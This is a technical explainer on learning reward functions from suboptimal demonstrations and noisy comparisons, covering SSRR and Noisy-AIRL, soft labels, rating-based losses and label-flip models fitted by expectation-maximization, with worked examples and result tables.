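Fu and colleagues warn that such a reward may merely encourage mimicry, and recommend splitting $f$ into a reward that depends only on the state and a separate correction term. The formula in the SSRR paper does not make this split. The split form of AIRL is still in use, for example in *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026). Other researchers have tried to avoid assumptions about the demonstrator. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) argues that existing models of human behavior are far from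 accurate, and reports that supervised learning can infer rewards from arbitrarily suboptimal demonstrations in simulated manipulation tasks.

SSRR can start from a reward that favors imitation because it uses that reward only to score noisy copies of one policy. The noise makes the copies less like the demonstrator, so their returns under that reward should fall, even if the same reward would also give a lower score to a policy better than the demonstrator.

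### From proxy returns to a final reward

After AIRL, SSRR injects noise into the learned policy as D-REX does, at 21 levels evenly spaced from 0 to 1, according to the 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues. In the second phase, SSRR sums the reward learned by AIRL along each trajectory and fits the sigmoid to these proxy returns by least squares.

Chen and colleagues compare the sigmoid to a low-pass filter, which removes rapid fluctuations from a signal and leaves the slow trend. The first reward comes from a neural network whose output can jump between similar inputs. The sigmoid has only four parameters, so it cannot follow these jumps across 21 noise levels, and much of the error averages out. An error that affects every trajectory at high noise remains, because it looks like part of the trend.

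The third phase discards the first reward and trains a new network to match the curve:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_i\left[\left(\sum_t \hat r_\theta(s_t^i,a_t^i)-\sigma(\eta^i)\right)^2\right]$$

The index $i$ runs over the noisy trajectories. In the example above, every trajectory with 50% noise has a target of 358, even if it earned a proxy return of 900 through luck or a fault in the first reward. The network must learn rewards for individual steps that add up to these totals. It ends up assigning high rewards to states that occur mostly in low-noise trajectories, such as running upright, and low rewards to states that occur mostly in high-noise ones, such as lying on the ground.

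Like T-REX and D-REX, SSRR trains on short snippets to get more data. A comparison can pass from whole trajectories to snippets unchanged, but a numerical target has to shrink with the length of the snippet:

$$\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{snippet}}\hat r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\;\approx\;\frac{\text{snippet length}}{\text{trajectory length}}\;\sigma(\eta)$$

A 100-step snippet from a 1,000-step trajectory with a target of 358 therefore has a target of 35.8. Chen and colleagues used snippets of 50 to 500 steps. The rule spreads the return evenly over the trajectory, but the true reward is often uneven. If a robot runs well for 400 steps and then falls over, snippets of equal length from before and after the fall have the same target. The network can learn that the earlier snippet is better only from other trajectories, in which falls come earlier or more often as noise increases.

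Once the model fits the data, the pairwise logistic loss keeps falling as the gaps between predicted returns widen, while the squared error is smallest when the predicted return equals the target and grows if the prediction overshoots. Regressing onto the curve therefore fixes both the zero point and the scale of the reward. But a falling curve is highest at zero noise, so no trajectory has a target above that of the AIRL policy itself, and the curve contains no direct information about better behavior. To extrapolate, SSRR relies on the network to continue a trend beyond the data, as T-REX and D-REX do.

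### Noisy-AIRL

The quality of the curve depends on how well the first reward scores noisy trajectories, and a discriminator trained in the ordinary way is poorly suited to scoring them. It learns from the behavior of the demonstrator and the current policy, but a policy that acts at random half the time soon reaches states that neither of them visits.

Errors in the unusual states that noise leads to matter a great deal because they affect the shape of the curve. In any one state, the expected reward of the noisy policy is $\eta$ times the average reward of a random action plus $1-\eta$ times the average reward of the original policy's actions, which is linear in $\eta$. If noise never changed which states the agent visited, expected return would also be linear. The bend that distinguishes SSRR's curve from a linear decline must therefore come from those unusual states.

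Chen and colleagues' solution, Noisy-AIRL, injects noise into the policy during AIRL training. The discriminator minimizes

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\left[\log D(s,a)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_\eta(a\mid s)}\log\left(1-D(s,a)\right)\right]$$

The first term is the usual penalty for failing to recognize the demonstrator, and the second penalizes mistaking the policy for the demonstrator. The samples for the second term now come from the noisy policy $\pi_\eta$, so the fraction in front adjusts for actions that are more common with noise than without. Suppose a policy in a game with four buttons picks one button 90% of the time and divides the rest equally among the others. At 20% noise, that button gets a weight of 1.17 and each of the others 0.43. The weights correct for the choice of action in a state but not for how the agent reached that state,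 so the discriminator still learns about the states that noise leads to.

In each round of training on the simulated robots, Chen and colleagues recorded five trajectories without noise and one each at 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% noise. The first reward therefore still has to generalize from at most 25% noise to the much higher levels it scores in the second phase. Scoring unfamiliar states is also a problem in more recent robot learning. *PROGRESSOR* bases its reward on estimated progress toward a goal, and during training it lowers the reward model's predictions for observations unlike those the model has learned from.

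### The regression and the data generator

SSRR differs from D-REX in both its loss and the source of its noisy trajectories. D-REX injects noise into a policy cloned from the demonstrations, while the full version of SSRR uses the policy from Noisy-AIRL. To separate the effects of these differences, Chen and colleagues trained both methods on trajectories from cloned, AIRL and Noisy-AIRL policies. They tested three simulated robots, with five datasets for each combination.

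They compared learned and true returns on training data and on new trajectories from agents at many stages of training, from poor to good. For both methods, they turned off the rule in Hopper and Ant that normally ends an episode when the robot enters an "unhealthy" state. That rule makes return almost proportional to episode length, so a constant reward of 1 per step would correlate almost perfectly with the true reward.

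The table gives the mean correlation with the true reward, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Task | Source of noisy trajectories | SSRR | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Cloned policy | 0.883 (0.052) | 0.845 (0.028) |
| HalfCheetah | AIRL | 0.917 (0.017) | 0.895 (0.029) |
| HalfCheetah | Noisy-AIRL | 0.941 (0.025) | 0.860 (0.018) |
| Hopper | Cloned policy | −0.050 (0.031) | −0.023 (0.129) |
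| Hopper | AIRL | 0.813 (0.031) | 0.797 (0.015) |
| Hopper | Noisy-AIRL | 0.940 (0.008) | 0.880 (0.017) |
| Ant | Cloned policy | 0.649 (0.071) | 0.621 (0.024) |
| Ant | AIRL | 0.615 (0.024) | 0.335 (0.045) |
| Ant | Noisy-AIRL | 0.970 (0.006) | 0.199 (0.010) |

On cloned data, regression makes almost no difference. The three-task average is 0.49 for SSRR and 0.48 for D-REX. The paper's abstract reports a correlation of about 0.75 for prior work, but the table supports that figure only if one uses D-REX's Hopper score from AIRL data.

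The effect of the generator is clearest on Hopper, where both methods fail on cloned data and do well on Noisy-AIRL data. The gap between SSRR and D-REX, each as published, is 0.963. Giving D-REX the Noisy-AIRL trajectories closes 0.903 of it, which leaves 0.060 attributable to the change of loss. On HalfCheetah, the gap is only 0.096, and the regression accounts for most of it, since D-REX gains only 0.015 from the better data.

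On Ant, Noisy-AIRL data raises SSRR's correlation from 0.649 to 0.970 but lowers D-REX's from 0.621 to 0.199. A falling sigmoid ranks the noise levels in the same order as D-REX does, so errors in the order cannot explain why SSRR succeeds and D-REX fails on the same trajectories. Chen and colleagues suggest that cloned data may fit the Luce-Shepard rule better on this task.

More specifically, performance may collapse early and then stay flat. In the earlier example, the curve gives 54 at 70% noise and 3 at 100%, on a scale of about 3,000, so regression gives the two almost the same low target, while a strict ordering still labels the first as better. A network can satisfy many such labels by rewarding something that tracks noise rather than quality, such as smooth joint movements. If that is what happened, Ant is the best evidence in the paper for using a curve, though it is only one task.

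Another fair comparison lets each method use the data that suits it best. D-REX's best correlations are 0.895 on HalfCheetah, 0.880 on Hopper and 0.621 on Ant, each from a different generator. SSRR with Noisy-AIRL still has higher correlations on all three, by 0.046, 0.060 and 0.349.

SSRR also ordered pairs of trajectories more accurately than D-REX, scoring 87.5% against 79.4% on HalfCheetah, 85.4% against 80.2% on Hopper, and 88.0% against 68.1% on Ant. Correlation favors a method that gets the spacing of returns right, but these results show that SSRR has an advantage even if only the order matters. D-REX's accuracy on Hopper is hard to reconcile with its near-zero correlation on cloned Hopper data, so the 80.2% presumably comes from one of the other generators.

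### Trained policies and a table-tennis robot

Chen and colleagues then trained new policies on the learned rewards and measured their true returns. The demonstrations came from partly trained agents, with one trajectory for HalfCheetah, four for Hopper and ten for Ant.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | SSRR | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,085 | 2,853 | 1,619 |
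| Hopper | 1,130 | 1,253 | 3,298 | 1,574 |
| Ant | 1,157 | 1,202 | 3,944 | 2,185 |

Both methods beat the best demonstration in every task, and SSRR earned between 76% and 110% more than D-REX. The results have only one column per method, so they do not show how much of SSRR's advantage comes from the regression and how much from Noisy-AIRL. For each method, the researchers also picked, from five reward functions, the one that correlated best with the true reward. Cui, Liu and colleagues point out in *Aux-AIRL* (2021) that nobody could make this choice in a real task.

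To test their method outside simulation, Chen and colleagues taught a Sawyer robot arm to hit a topspin stroke in table tennis. They guided the arm by hand through five mediocre strokes that barely cleared the net. Because they controlled the arm through its joint speeds, they could not simply substitute random actions. Instead, they added smooth random disturbances to each joint's speed. The number of disturbances rose from none at level 0 to eight at level 8, and performance got clearly worse over that range.

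The SSRR policy succeeded on 75% of its strokes, against 20% for the AIRL policy. In ten successful strokes, the ball returned at an average of 162 pixels per second in the camera image, 32% faster than in the demonstrations. Its downward acceleration, which the researchers used to measure topspin, was 14% higher. The abstract reports 40% more topspin, presumably after subtracting the part due to gravity. The differences in speed and acceleration were statistically significant, but the SSRR averages exclude the 25% of strokes that failed. The experiment shows that SSRR can improve on human demonstrations with a real robot, but because it did not include D-REX, it does not show that a strict ordering of the same noisy strokes would have done worse.

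## The case for soft labels and soft ranks

SSRR replaces comparisons with a numerical target for every trajectory. A soft label keeps the comparison and attaches a number to it, such as 0.7 for "A is better than B". The pairwise logistic loss can use this number as its target without modification, but researchers use the number to mean three different things.

### Frequency, strength and trust

A soft label may record how often judges choose A over B. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines soft labels this way, as estimates of the probability that a person prefers A. Training then moves the model's predicted win probabilities toward the observed win rates, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains.

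It may instead record strength, meaning how much better A is. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, give the example of a person who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. The two choices do not show which preference is stronger. Or the number may express trust in the record. A designer who suspects that one label in ten is wrong can write 0.9 on all of them. (Some methods let the reward model set this number itself as it learns, which brings them close to inferring a latent ranking.)

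A soft label can be read as the frequency of votes, the strength of a preference, or the trust placed in the label, and confusing these meanings causes errors. Suppose two robots run the same course and one finishes a single step ahead. Ten judges will all pick the winner, so the frequency is 1 although the difference in quality is tiny. A learner that treats this frequency as strength will rate the winner as vastly better. If instead one robot is fast and reckless and the other is slow and careful, the judges may split five to five even though each of them feels strongly. Treating the resulting 0.5 as strength would imply that the runs are equally good, and treating it as trust would imply that the label is worthless. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) recommends soft labels because they can preserve valid disagreement, but this works only if the learner treats them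 as frequencies.

Rating scales that use words can cause the same confusion. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out that the developers of the language model Llama 3 asked annotators for four degrees of preference, then merged the top two and discarded the others. Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer this response, so that the label describes a frequency rather than a strength. Their theory requires the labels to match the population's preferences on average, which they won't if annotators keep using "slightly better" for small differences that everybody can see.

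ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, treats the strength of a preference separately from the choice itself. It sorts comparisons from strongest to weakest, if necessary within a single annotator's work, and trains the reward model so that the gaps in predicted reward follow that order. The researchers tested several measures of strength on a dataset of language-model responses with four annotations per comparison. Using agreement among the annotators raised accuracy on an outside benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over the ordinary pairwise loss. Using the annotators' own statements of strength ("slight" or "clear") added only 0.6 points, which could be chance, and using response times did not help.

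### Where a soft label stops

Write $d$ for the gap in predicted return, $\hat R(A)-\hat R(B)$, and $p=1/(1+e^{-d})$ for the resulting probability that A wins. With a soft label $q$, the loss and its slope are

$$\ell(d)=-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),\qquad \frac{d\ell}{dd}=p-q$$

For a hard label, with $q=1$, the slope is always negative. If the pair is free, meaning that nothing else constrains its two returns, the gap therefore grows without limit. A soft label below 1 stops the growth where $p=q$, at

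$$d^*=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A vote of 7 to 3 gives $q=0.7$ and a gap of 0.85. Entering the ten votes as separate hard comparisons gives the same gap, because seven push it up and three push it down. The soft label's advantage here is over a majority vote, which discards the three dissenting votes. Majority votes remain common. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), a language model judges each pair of trajectories three times and the majority decides, so 2 to 1 and 3 to 0 produce the same label. With soft labels, the gap would stop at 0.69 for a 2 to 1 vote and have no limit for a 3 to 0 vote.

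Small panels also estimate frequency imprecisely. If 70% of all judges prefer A, the share among ten of them has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. An error of that size moves the stopping point from 0.85 to either 0.22 or 1.70.

Soft labels can also contradict each other where hard labels would not. Suppose judges prefer A to B by 7 to 3, and B to C by 7 to 3. Each vote implies a gap in return of about 0.85, and the two gaps add up to 1.69, which implies that A should beat C with a probability of 0.84. If the judges prefer A to C by only 7 to 3 as well, the votes still fit the strict ordering A, B, C, but no set of returns fits all three. Minimizing the loss then gives gaps of 0.58 between A and B, 0.58 between B and C, and 1.15 between A and C.

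Uniform label smoothing applies one level of trust to every pair, replacing each 1 with $1-\varepsilon$ and each 0 with $\varepsilon$. *GRAM* (2025), which trains a language model as a general-purpose reward model, shows that for a pair that A won this is the same as

$$-\log p+\varepsilon\,d$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second is a penalty that grows with the gap. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, their total is lowest when the gap is $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.20. Smoothing was critical for the reward models in *GRAM*, although in other work it had often helped language models little.

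Smoothing gives every pair the same soft label, so it adds no information about which pairs are close. Chen and colleagues' midpoint objection therefore still applies. A trajectory with 1% noise still falls exactly halfway between those with 0% and 100% noise, although both gaps now stop growing at 1.63.

A soft label can also serve as a weight instead of a target. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* takes this approach to training language models directly on preferences, with a loss that amounts to

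$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2q-1)d}}$$

For $q=0.7$, the weight $2q-1$ is 0.4. When the gap is zero, both versions widen it with a strength of 0.2. When the gap reaches 2, the target version narrows it with a strength of 0.18, but the weighted version still widens it with a strength of 0.05. The weight slows the growth of the gap but never stops it. For ties, a target of 0.5 pulls the returns together, while a weight of zero removes the pair from the loss.

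Stopping at the right gap does not guarantee a better policy. In a toy problem from the same paper, the training data cluster around two of 100 actions. The target version matched the preferences accurately, but the final policy was tied to the data and still favored a low-reward cluster. Hard labels and weights exaggerated the gaps enough to overcome the data's influence. Weighting also did better than targets in tests on text, especially where most labels were only moderately confident, though a language model supplied those labels.

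### Soft labels from noise levels

One could also use the difference between D-REX's noise levels as a measure of strength. The following rule is only an illustration and not part of D-REX. If A has noise level $\eta_A$ and B has the higher level $\eta_B$, set

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-5(\eta_B-\eta_A)}}$$

A noise gap of 0.05 then gives a label of 0.56, close to a tie, and a gap of 0.5 gives 0.92. Inserting the rule into the formula for the stopping point yields

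$$\hat R(A)-\hat R(B)=5(\eta_B-\eta_A)$$

The function $\hat R=c-5\eta$ satisfies this for every pair, with any constant $c$. Training on these labels therefore amounts to fitting a straight noise-performance curve with a logistic loss instead of SSRR's squared error. The factor of 5 sets the line's slope, and the designer has to choose it.

This handles the trajectory at 1% noise, which is now 0.05 below the clean one and 4.95 above the random one. But the straight line is wrong wherever performance falls unevenly as noise increases. In the earlier sigmoid example for SSRR, a trajectory with 50% noise has already lost 88% of the performance it can lose, while the line puts the loss at 50%.

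Computing the labels from a fitted curve instead of the noise levels would fix this. At the flat end of the same example, labels based on noise alone give a trajectory with 70% noise a 0.82 probability of being preferred to one with 100% noise. Labels based on the curve, scaled so that the whole drop still equals 5, give it 0.52. But this version needs the same proxy returns and curve fit as SSRR, so the main remaining difference is the loss. The logistic loss limits the influence of any one pair, which helps when a target is badly wrong. It is also less precise about large gaps, since gaps of 4 and 5 correspond to nearly the same probabilities, 0.98 and 0.99.

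### Ratings and soft ranks

Another way to get more than an order from people is to have them rate one trajectory at a time. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a comparison provides only one bit of information and gives the judge no way to say that both options are bad. Their method scales predicted returns to between 0 and 1 and divides that range into classes such as "bad", "ok" and "good", choosing the boundaries so that each class contains as many trajectories as the human put there. For a scaled return $\tilde R$, the predicted probability of the class between boundaries $b_i$ and $b_{i+1}$ is proportional to

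$$e^{-k(\tilde R-b_i)(\tilde R-b_{i+1})}$$

where $k$ reflects how noisy the ratings are. The exponent is positive inside the class and largest at its midpoint, so training pulls all trajectories with the same rating toward the same return. In simulated tests, five or six classes beat pairwise comparisons on a walking robot. On a four-legged robot, two or three classes did, and adding more made the results worse.

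Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, remove the boundaries. Their method, R4, repeatedly draws one trajectory from each of the $n$ rating classes, predicts their returns and ranks them from 0 to $n-1$. The loss compares each predicted rank $\hat\rho_i$ with the human rating $c_i$:

$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(\hat\rho_i-c_i)^2$$

If three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. Ordinary ranks change in jumps, so a small change in a predicted return usually leaves them unchanged and gives the network nothing to learn from. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which shift gradually when two returns are close. Soft ranks differ from soft labels because they soften only the model's prediction, and the human's rating remains a whole number.

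R4's loss is guaranteed to be smallest for exactly those reward functions that give every trajectory in a higher class a larger return than every trajectory in a lower one. This guarantee assumes that the ratings contain no errors, that the network can represent the true reward, and that the soft ranks equal the ordinary ones. It still holds if the soft ranks are off by up to 0.41 when there are four classes. The earlier method can exclude the true reward, because true returns do not have to lie at the midpoint of their class.

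R4's guarantee covers only the order of the classes. It allows the same reward functions as a full set of strict comparisons between them, so the step from "bad" to "ok" can be a hundred times larger than the step from "ok" to "good". Unlike the pairwise logistic loss, R4's loss reaches zero once the ranks are right, so it doesn't keep pushing the gaps wider.

Real ratings contain errors. Kharyal and colleagues show in an appendix that, with such errors, the best rank for a trajectory is its average rating, so the order stays correct as long as better trajectories get higher ratings on average. They do not account for the fact that a misrated trajectory also enters the draw as a member of the wrong class. In a simulated pendulum task, R4 with 80% of ratings wrong did about as well as the older method with 10% wrong. But these errors were the mildest kind, each moving a trajectory by only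 one class.

The table gives the average true return of policies trained on a fixed set of ratings.

| Task | Source of ratings | R4 | White and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Simulated | −19.9 | −39.1 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | Simulated | 9,212 | 8,486 |
| HalfCheetah | Simulated | 3,638 | 1,746 |
| Reacher | Human | −27.7 | −44.6 |
| Hopper | Human | 1,410 | 724 |

With simulated ratings, the difference in final return was statistically significant only on Reacher, although R4 learned significantly faster on the other two tasks. Eight people provided the human ratings, choosing their own scales and using between 4 and 12 classes. R4 was significantly better on both tasks with human ratings.

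The researchers also collected feedback during training on six simulated tasks and compared R4 with the older rating method and three methods that learn from pairwise comparisons. R4 reached a significantly higher final return than all four other methods on four of the tasks. On a task that requires a humanoid to stand up, R4's return was 537, and no other method's was more than about 30.

The test counted one rating as equal to one comparison, even though a comparison requires a person to watch two trajectories. But the simulated ratings were very detailed. For the first 40 ratings, the simulated teacher sorted trajectories by true return into as many as 17 ranges, so each rating could convey about four bits, while a comparison conveys one. R4 also used its own schedule for requesting feedback. The results therefore suggest that detailed ratings are more useful than comparisons, but they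 do not isolate the effect of soft ranks. The tests on fixed data do isolate the effect of the loss, but they compare it only with the older rating method, and the human study did not include pairwise comparisons.

### Clean and noisy soft labels

Liu and colleagues tested graded labels on reward models for language. A large reward model supplied a probability for each pair of responses, and smaller models then trained on that probability itself, on versions rounded at random to five or three levels, or on a hard label drawn at random with that probability. All four kinds of label are correct on average, so with unlimited data they would lead to the same result. With limited data the finer labels contain less random error, and accuracy on an outside benchmark rose accordingly:

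| Small model | Hard label | Three levels | Five levels | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 76.7% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 81.9% |
| Gemma | 82.4% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a single middle level. But the hard labels in this experiment were random draws, so a pair whose better item had a 0.7 probability of winning got the wrong winner 30% of the time. Hard labels from a majority vote among several judges would be a stronger baseline.

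The effect of noise in soft labels is clearer in ordinary classification, where a model sorts single items into classes. In *Learning with Confidence*, de Vries and Thierens (2024) first simulated two overlapping clouds of points and estimated the center of each. A hard label named the cloud that a point came from, and a soft label gave the exact probability that it came from each cloud. Soft labels produced better estimates at every sample size, and their advantage was largest when there were few points.

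The researchers then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the soft labels and left the hard labels clean. The noisy soft labels were still better with few points, but the clean hard labels were better beyond about 50 points. One probable reason is that probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so the noise does not average out. For example, a true probability of 0.01 becomes about 0.045 on average once negative values are set to zero. More data does not remove this error, but it does reduce the error caused by randomness in the clean hard labels.

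In a larger test on 17 realistic datasets, de Vries and Thierens derived the hard labels from the same soft labels by taking the most likely class, so noise affected both. Without noise, the best soft-label method significantly outperformed the best hard-label methods with three of four types of classifier and matched them with the fourth. Groups of classifiers trained on soft labels remained the best at predicting the true class under all four kinds of simulated human miscalibration, such as probabilities that are too extreme or too moderate. Under random noise, hard labels did as well or slightly better when the original labels were fairly certain.

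Miscalibration could do more harm in reward learning, where the size of the gap between trajectories affects the reward. At the highest setting in the study, overconfidence turns a true probability of 70% into 84%. The two trajectories keep their order, but the stopping point for the gap between them nearly doubles, from 0.85 to 1.68.

Their one real dataset contained 717 urine cultures that medical experts had labeled for infection, with a confidence score for each. Soft and hard labels predicted the experts' diagnoses about equally well, but soft labels were much better at reproducing the experts' confidence.

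### Tests on trajectories

Researchers who learn rewards from trajectories still rarely use graded labels. *TREND* (2025) describes the usual labels, which only let a judge prefer one trajectory or declare a tie. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) varied how close two returns had to be before a simulated judge called a tie, and performance improved when the judge drew finer distinctions. This result supports more detailed feedback, but the experiment did not test degrees of preference because each label was still "better", "worse" or "equal".

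In the closest recent test, Kaufmann and colleagues applied ResponseRank to three simulated robots and a highway driving task. They used 5,000 comparisons per task and measured the strength of each preference by the true difference in return. The reward models generally became more accurate and the policies better, but with five runs per setting, the differences often fell within the margin of error. Real measures of preference strength would be noisier, so they would presumably help less.

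*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used error-free simulated labels for its main experiments, then tested crowd-sourced preferences between trajectories. None of the methods tested fitted the human labels well, and choosing informative questions worked no better than choosing questions at random. The paper suggests that the annotators may have been applying several standards. Soft labels would record this disagreement, but a single reward function could reproduce it only by giving the disputed trajectories similar returns.

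## The case for inferring the true ranking together with the reward

A soft label can come from a vote, a rating or a designer's guess about the error rate. A learner can also estimate it from the comparisons themselves. If other comparisons rank A above B and B above C, a label that ranks C above A looks suspect, and each further comparison that fits the order A, B, C makes it more suspect. Latent-ranking methods assume that some comparisons are wrong and search for the reward whose ranking best explains the whole set.

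### The label-flip model

In the simplest version, the true reward puts all trajectories in a definite order, and chance flips each recorded comparison with probability $\varepsilon$. If a candidate ranking contradicts $m$ of the $n$ recorded labels, the probability of the record is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{n-m}\,\varepsilon^{m}$$

At $\varepsilon=0.2$, each extra contradiction makes the record a quarter as likely, so the best ranking is the one that contradicts the fewest labels. A computer can try every order of twelve trajectories, but twenty trajectories have more than two quintillion orders. The number of contradictions also changes in jumps, so it provides no gradient for training a neural network.

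The usual way around this is to replace the definite order with the Bradley-Terry formula. Write $d$ for the predicted return of the recorded winner minus that of the recorded loser, and $p=1/(1+e^{-d})$ for the probability that the true preference was for the recorded winner. The recorded label is then either a true preference that survived or the opposite preference after a flip. Summing the logarithm of its probability over all pairs gives the log-likelihood:

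$$\ell(\theta,\varepsilon)=\sum_i \log\left[(1-\varepsilon)\,p_i+\varepsilon\,(1-p_i)\right]$$

The learner estimates $\varepsilon$ along with the parameters $\theta$ of the reward model.

The extra parameter can account for records that soft labels cannot, such as the three 7 to 3 votes for A over B, B over C and A over C. If the reward gaps are wide and 30% of votes are flipped, each correct preference gets 70% of the votes, which matches all three results.

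The learner can't estimate the flip rate from a single pair. A 70% share of the votes is consistent with $p=0.7$ and no flips, with $p=0.75$ and 10% flips, or with $p=1$ and 30% flips. The learner can distinguish these cases only because one reward function has to account for many pairs.

Some versions let the flip rate vary. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses two rates, one for each direction of error. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, the rate depends on the content of the two responses and how they relate. Such models cover more kinds of error, but they also have more ways to misclassify a correct label as flipped.

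### Expectation-maximization, one step at a time

Expectation-maximization is a standard procedure for fitting models with hidden variables, which here are the answers to the question "is this label right?". It alternates between two steps. The first holds the reward and the flip rate fixed and uses Bayes' rule to compute the chance $w$ that each label is right:

$$w=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)}$$

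In terms of log-odds, this becomes a simple sum:

$$\log\frac{w}{1-w}=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}+d$$

Suppose $\varepsilon=0.2$. At first the model scores both trajectories equally, so $d=0$ and $w=0.8$. If it later scores the other trajectory higher by 2, $d$ is −2 and $p$ is 0.12. The two terms in the denominator are then 0.8 × 0.12, or about 0.095, and 0.2 × 0.88, or 0.176, so $w$ falls to 0.35.

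The second step refits the reward by minimizing

$$-\sum_i\left[w_i\log p_i+(1-w_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$$

This is the soft-label loss with $w$ as the target. The label now counts as 35% for the recorded winner and 65% for the other trajectory. The step also sets $\varepsilon$ to the average of $1-w$, so if labels are right with an average probability of 0.85, the new flip rate is 0.15. The procedure then repeats with the new reward and flip rate.

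If no other comparison constrains a pair, a target of 0.35 moves its gap from −2 to −0.61. With the flip rate still at 0.2, the next two rounds give $w=0.68$ and $w=0.90$. Each round moves the gap by 1.39 toward the recorded label, so the learner ends up assigning a high probability to a label it first rated as probably wrong. Only other comparisons can prevent this, by holding the gap near −2. The learner therefore detects errors only to the extent that its reward generalizes from one pair to another.

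A network that can memorize its training data comes close to treating every pair as unconstrained. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues met this problem in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), when they fitted a reward and a flip rate to experts' comparisons of crystals. Their reward model fitted the training comparisons almost perfectly, so nearly every label looked right. They therefore fitted the model on four fifths of the comparisons and estimated the flip rate on the remaining fifth, rotating through all five parts.

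The estimated flip rate was about 5% of 3,504 labels, but 21% of the votes disagreed with a hand-designed score for the property the experts were judging. In a separate test, ten experts compared the same 200 pairs, and 44 of the 45 pairings of experts disagreed less often than they would have if their departures from the score had been independent. Most of the disagreement with the score therefore seems to come from a standard the experts share. The flip rate measures only how often labels depart from the fitted reward, so it does not count an error that affects the whole data set in the same way and becomes part of the reward.

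*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies expectation-maximization to language models, estimating a separate reliability for each annotator when the data include annotator identities. Tested with four training losses on each of two models, the method raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of response quality, by 1.3 to 7.0 percentage points in all eight cases. It beat label smoothing in six of them. Label smoothing treats every label as equally reliable, so this is some evidence that estimating reliability label by label is worthwhile.

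### The reversal ambiguity

The data cannot settle which way the reward points. Reversing the reward changes the sign of every gap, so $p$ becomes $1-p$. If $\varepsilon$ also becomes $1-\varepsilon$, the probability of a recorded label is

$$\varepsilon\,(1-p)+(1-\varepsilon)\,p$$

which is what it was before. Suppose a robot's record mostly favors running forward. It fits a robot that should run forward and judges who err 20% of the time. It fits equally well a robot that should run backward and judges who err 80% of the time. More labels of the same kind cannot help.

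Something outside the likelihood has to fix the direction. Okabe and colleagues restrict $\varepsilon$ to values below one half, which means assuming that most labels are right. This restriction would favor the wrong direction with labels like those for the pen-holding hand, 60% of which contradicted the benchmark's reward. A few comparisons that the designer knows to be correct can also fix the direction.

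Cao and colleagues prove that their reliability estimates converge to the true values from any starting point between 0 and 1. But the proof removes the ambiguity by assuming that the model's preferences already match the true ones.

### How an early mistake can reject correct labels

The procedure uses the current reward to judge the labels and then uses the labels to improve the reward, so an early mistake can reinforce itself. Suppose the first few comparisons show fast robots falling over, and the reward model learns to penalize speed. The next label correctly favors a fast robot, but the model gives the slow one a reward 4 higher. With a flip rate of 0.2, the procedure calculates a probability of only 0.07 that the label is right, and the refit treats it as strong evidence for the slow robot.

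A label becomes more likely wrong than right once the model favors the other trajectory by more than $\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. This threshold falls from 1.39 at a flip rate of 0.2 to 0.41 at 0.4. Each correct label that the learner rejects raises its estimate of the flip rate, which lowers the threshold for rejecting other labels.

One precaution is to start with gaps close to zero, so that every label is treated as equally reliable at first. Another is to start from a model that is already roughly right, as Cao and colleagues did with instruction-trained language models. They warn that a badly misaligned starting model could lead their method to treat the wrong labels as reliable. Even with a good model, the starting estimate of reliability mattered. In their largest success, a value of 0.9 gave a win rate of 35.5%, compared with 28.5% for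 ordinary training, but values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 all gave about 31%, so much of the seven-point gain depended on choosing this value well.

### RIME: filtering and flipping single labels

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) replaces the graded label weights of expectation-maximization with hard decisions. It keeps labels with a small pairwise logistic loss, reverses those with a very large one and leaves out the rest. The reasoning is that deep networks learn general patterns before they memorize errors, so wrong labels have a high loss early in training.

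RIME keeps a label if its loss is below a threshold, which is based on the loss on trusted labels. If that loss is never above 0.2, the model gives each trusted label a probability of at least 0.82. If such a label were flipped by chance, the model would give the flipped version a probability of at most 0.18, and its loss would be at least 1.71. A smaller loss therefore suggests that the label is right. RIME adds a margin to this threshold because the policy keeps producing unfamiliar trajectories during training. The margin starts at three standard deviations of the loss and shrinks to one. RIME reverses a label only if its loss exceeds 6.9, which means the model gives it less than one chance in a thousand.

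To reduce early mistakes, Cheng and colleagues pretrain the reward model before any human feedback arrives. The agent explores using a bonus for reaching unusual states, and the reward model learns to predict this bonus. The bonus does not reflect preferences about the task, but learning to predict it gives the model a better starting point than random weights and helps the agent keep the skills it learned while exploring.

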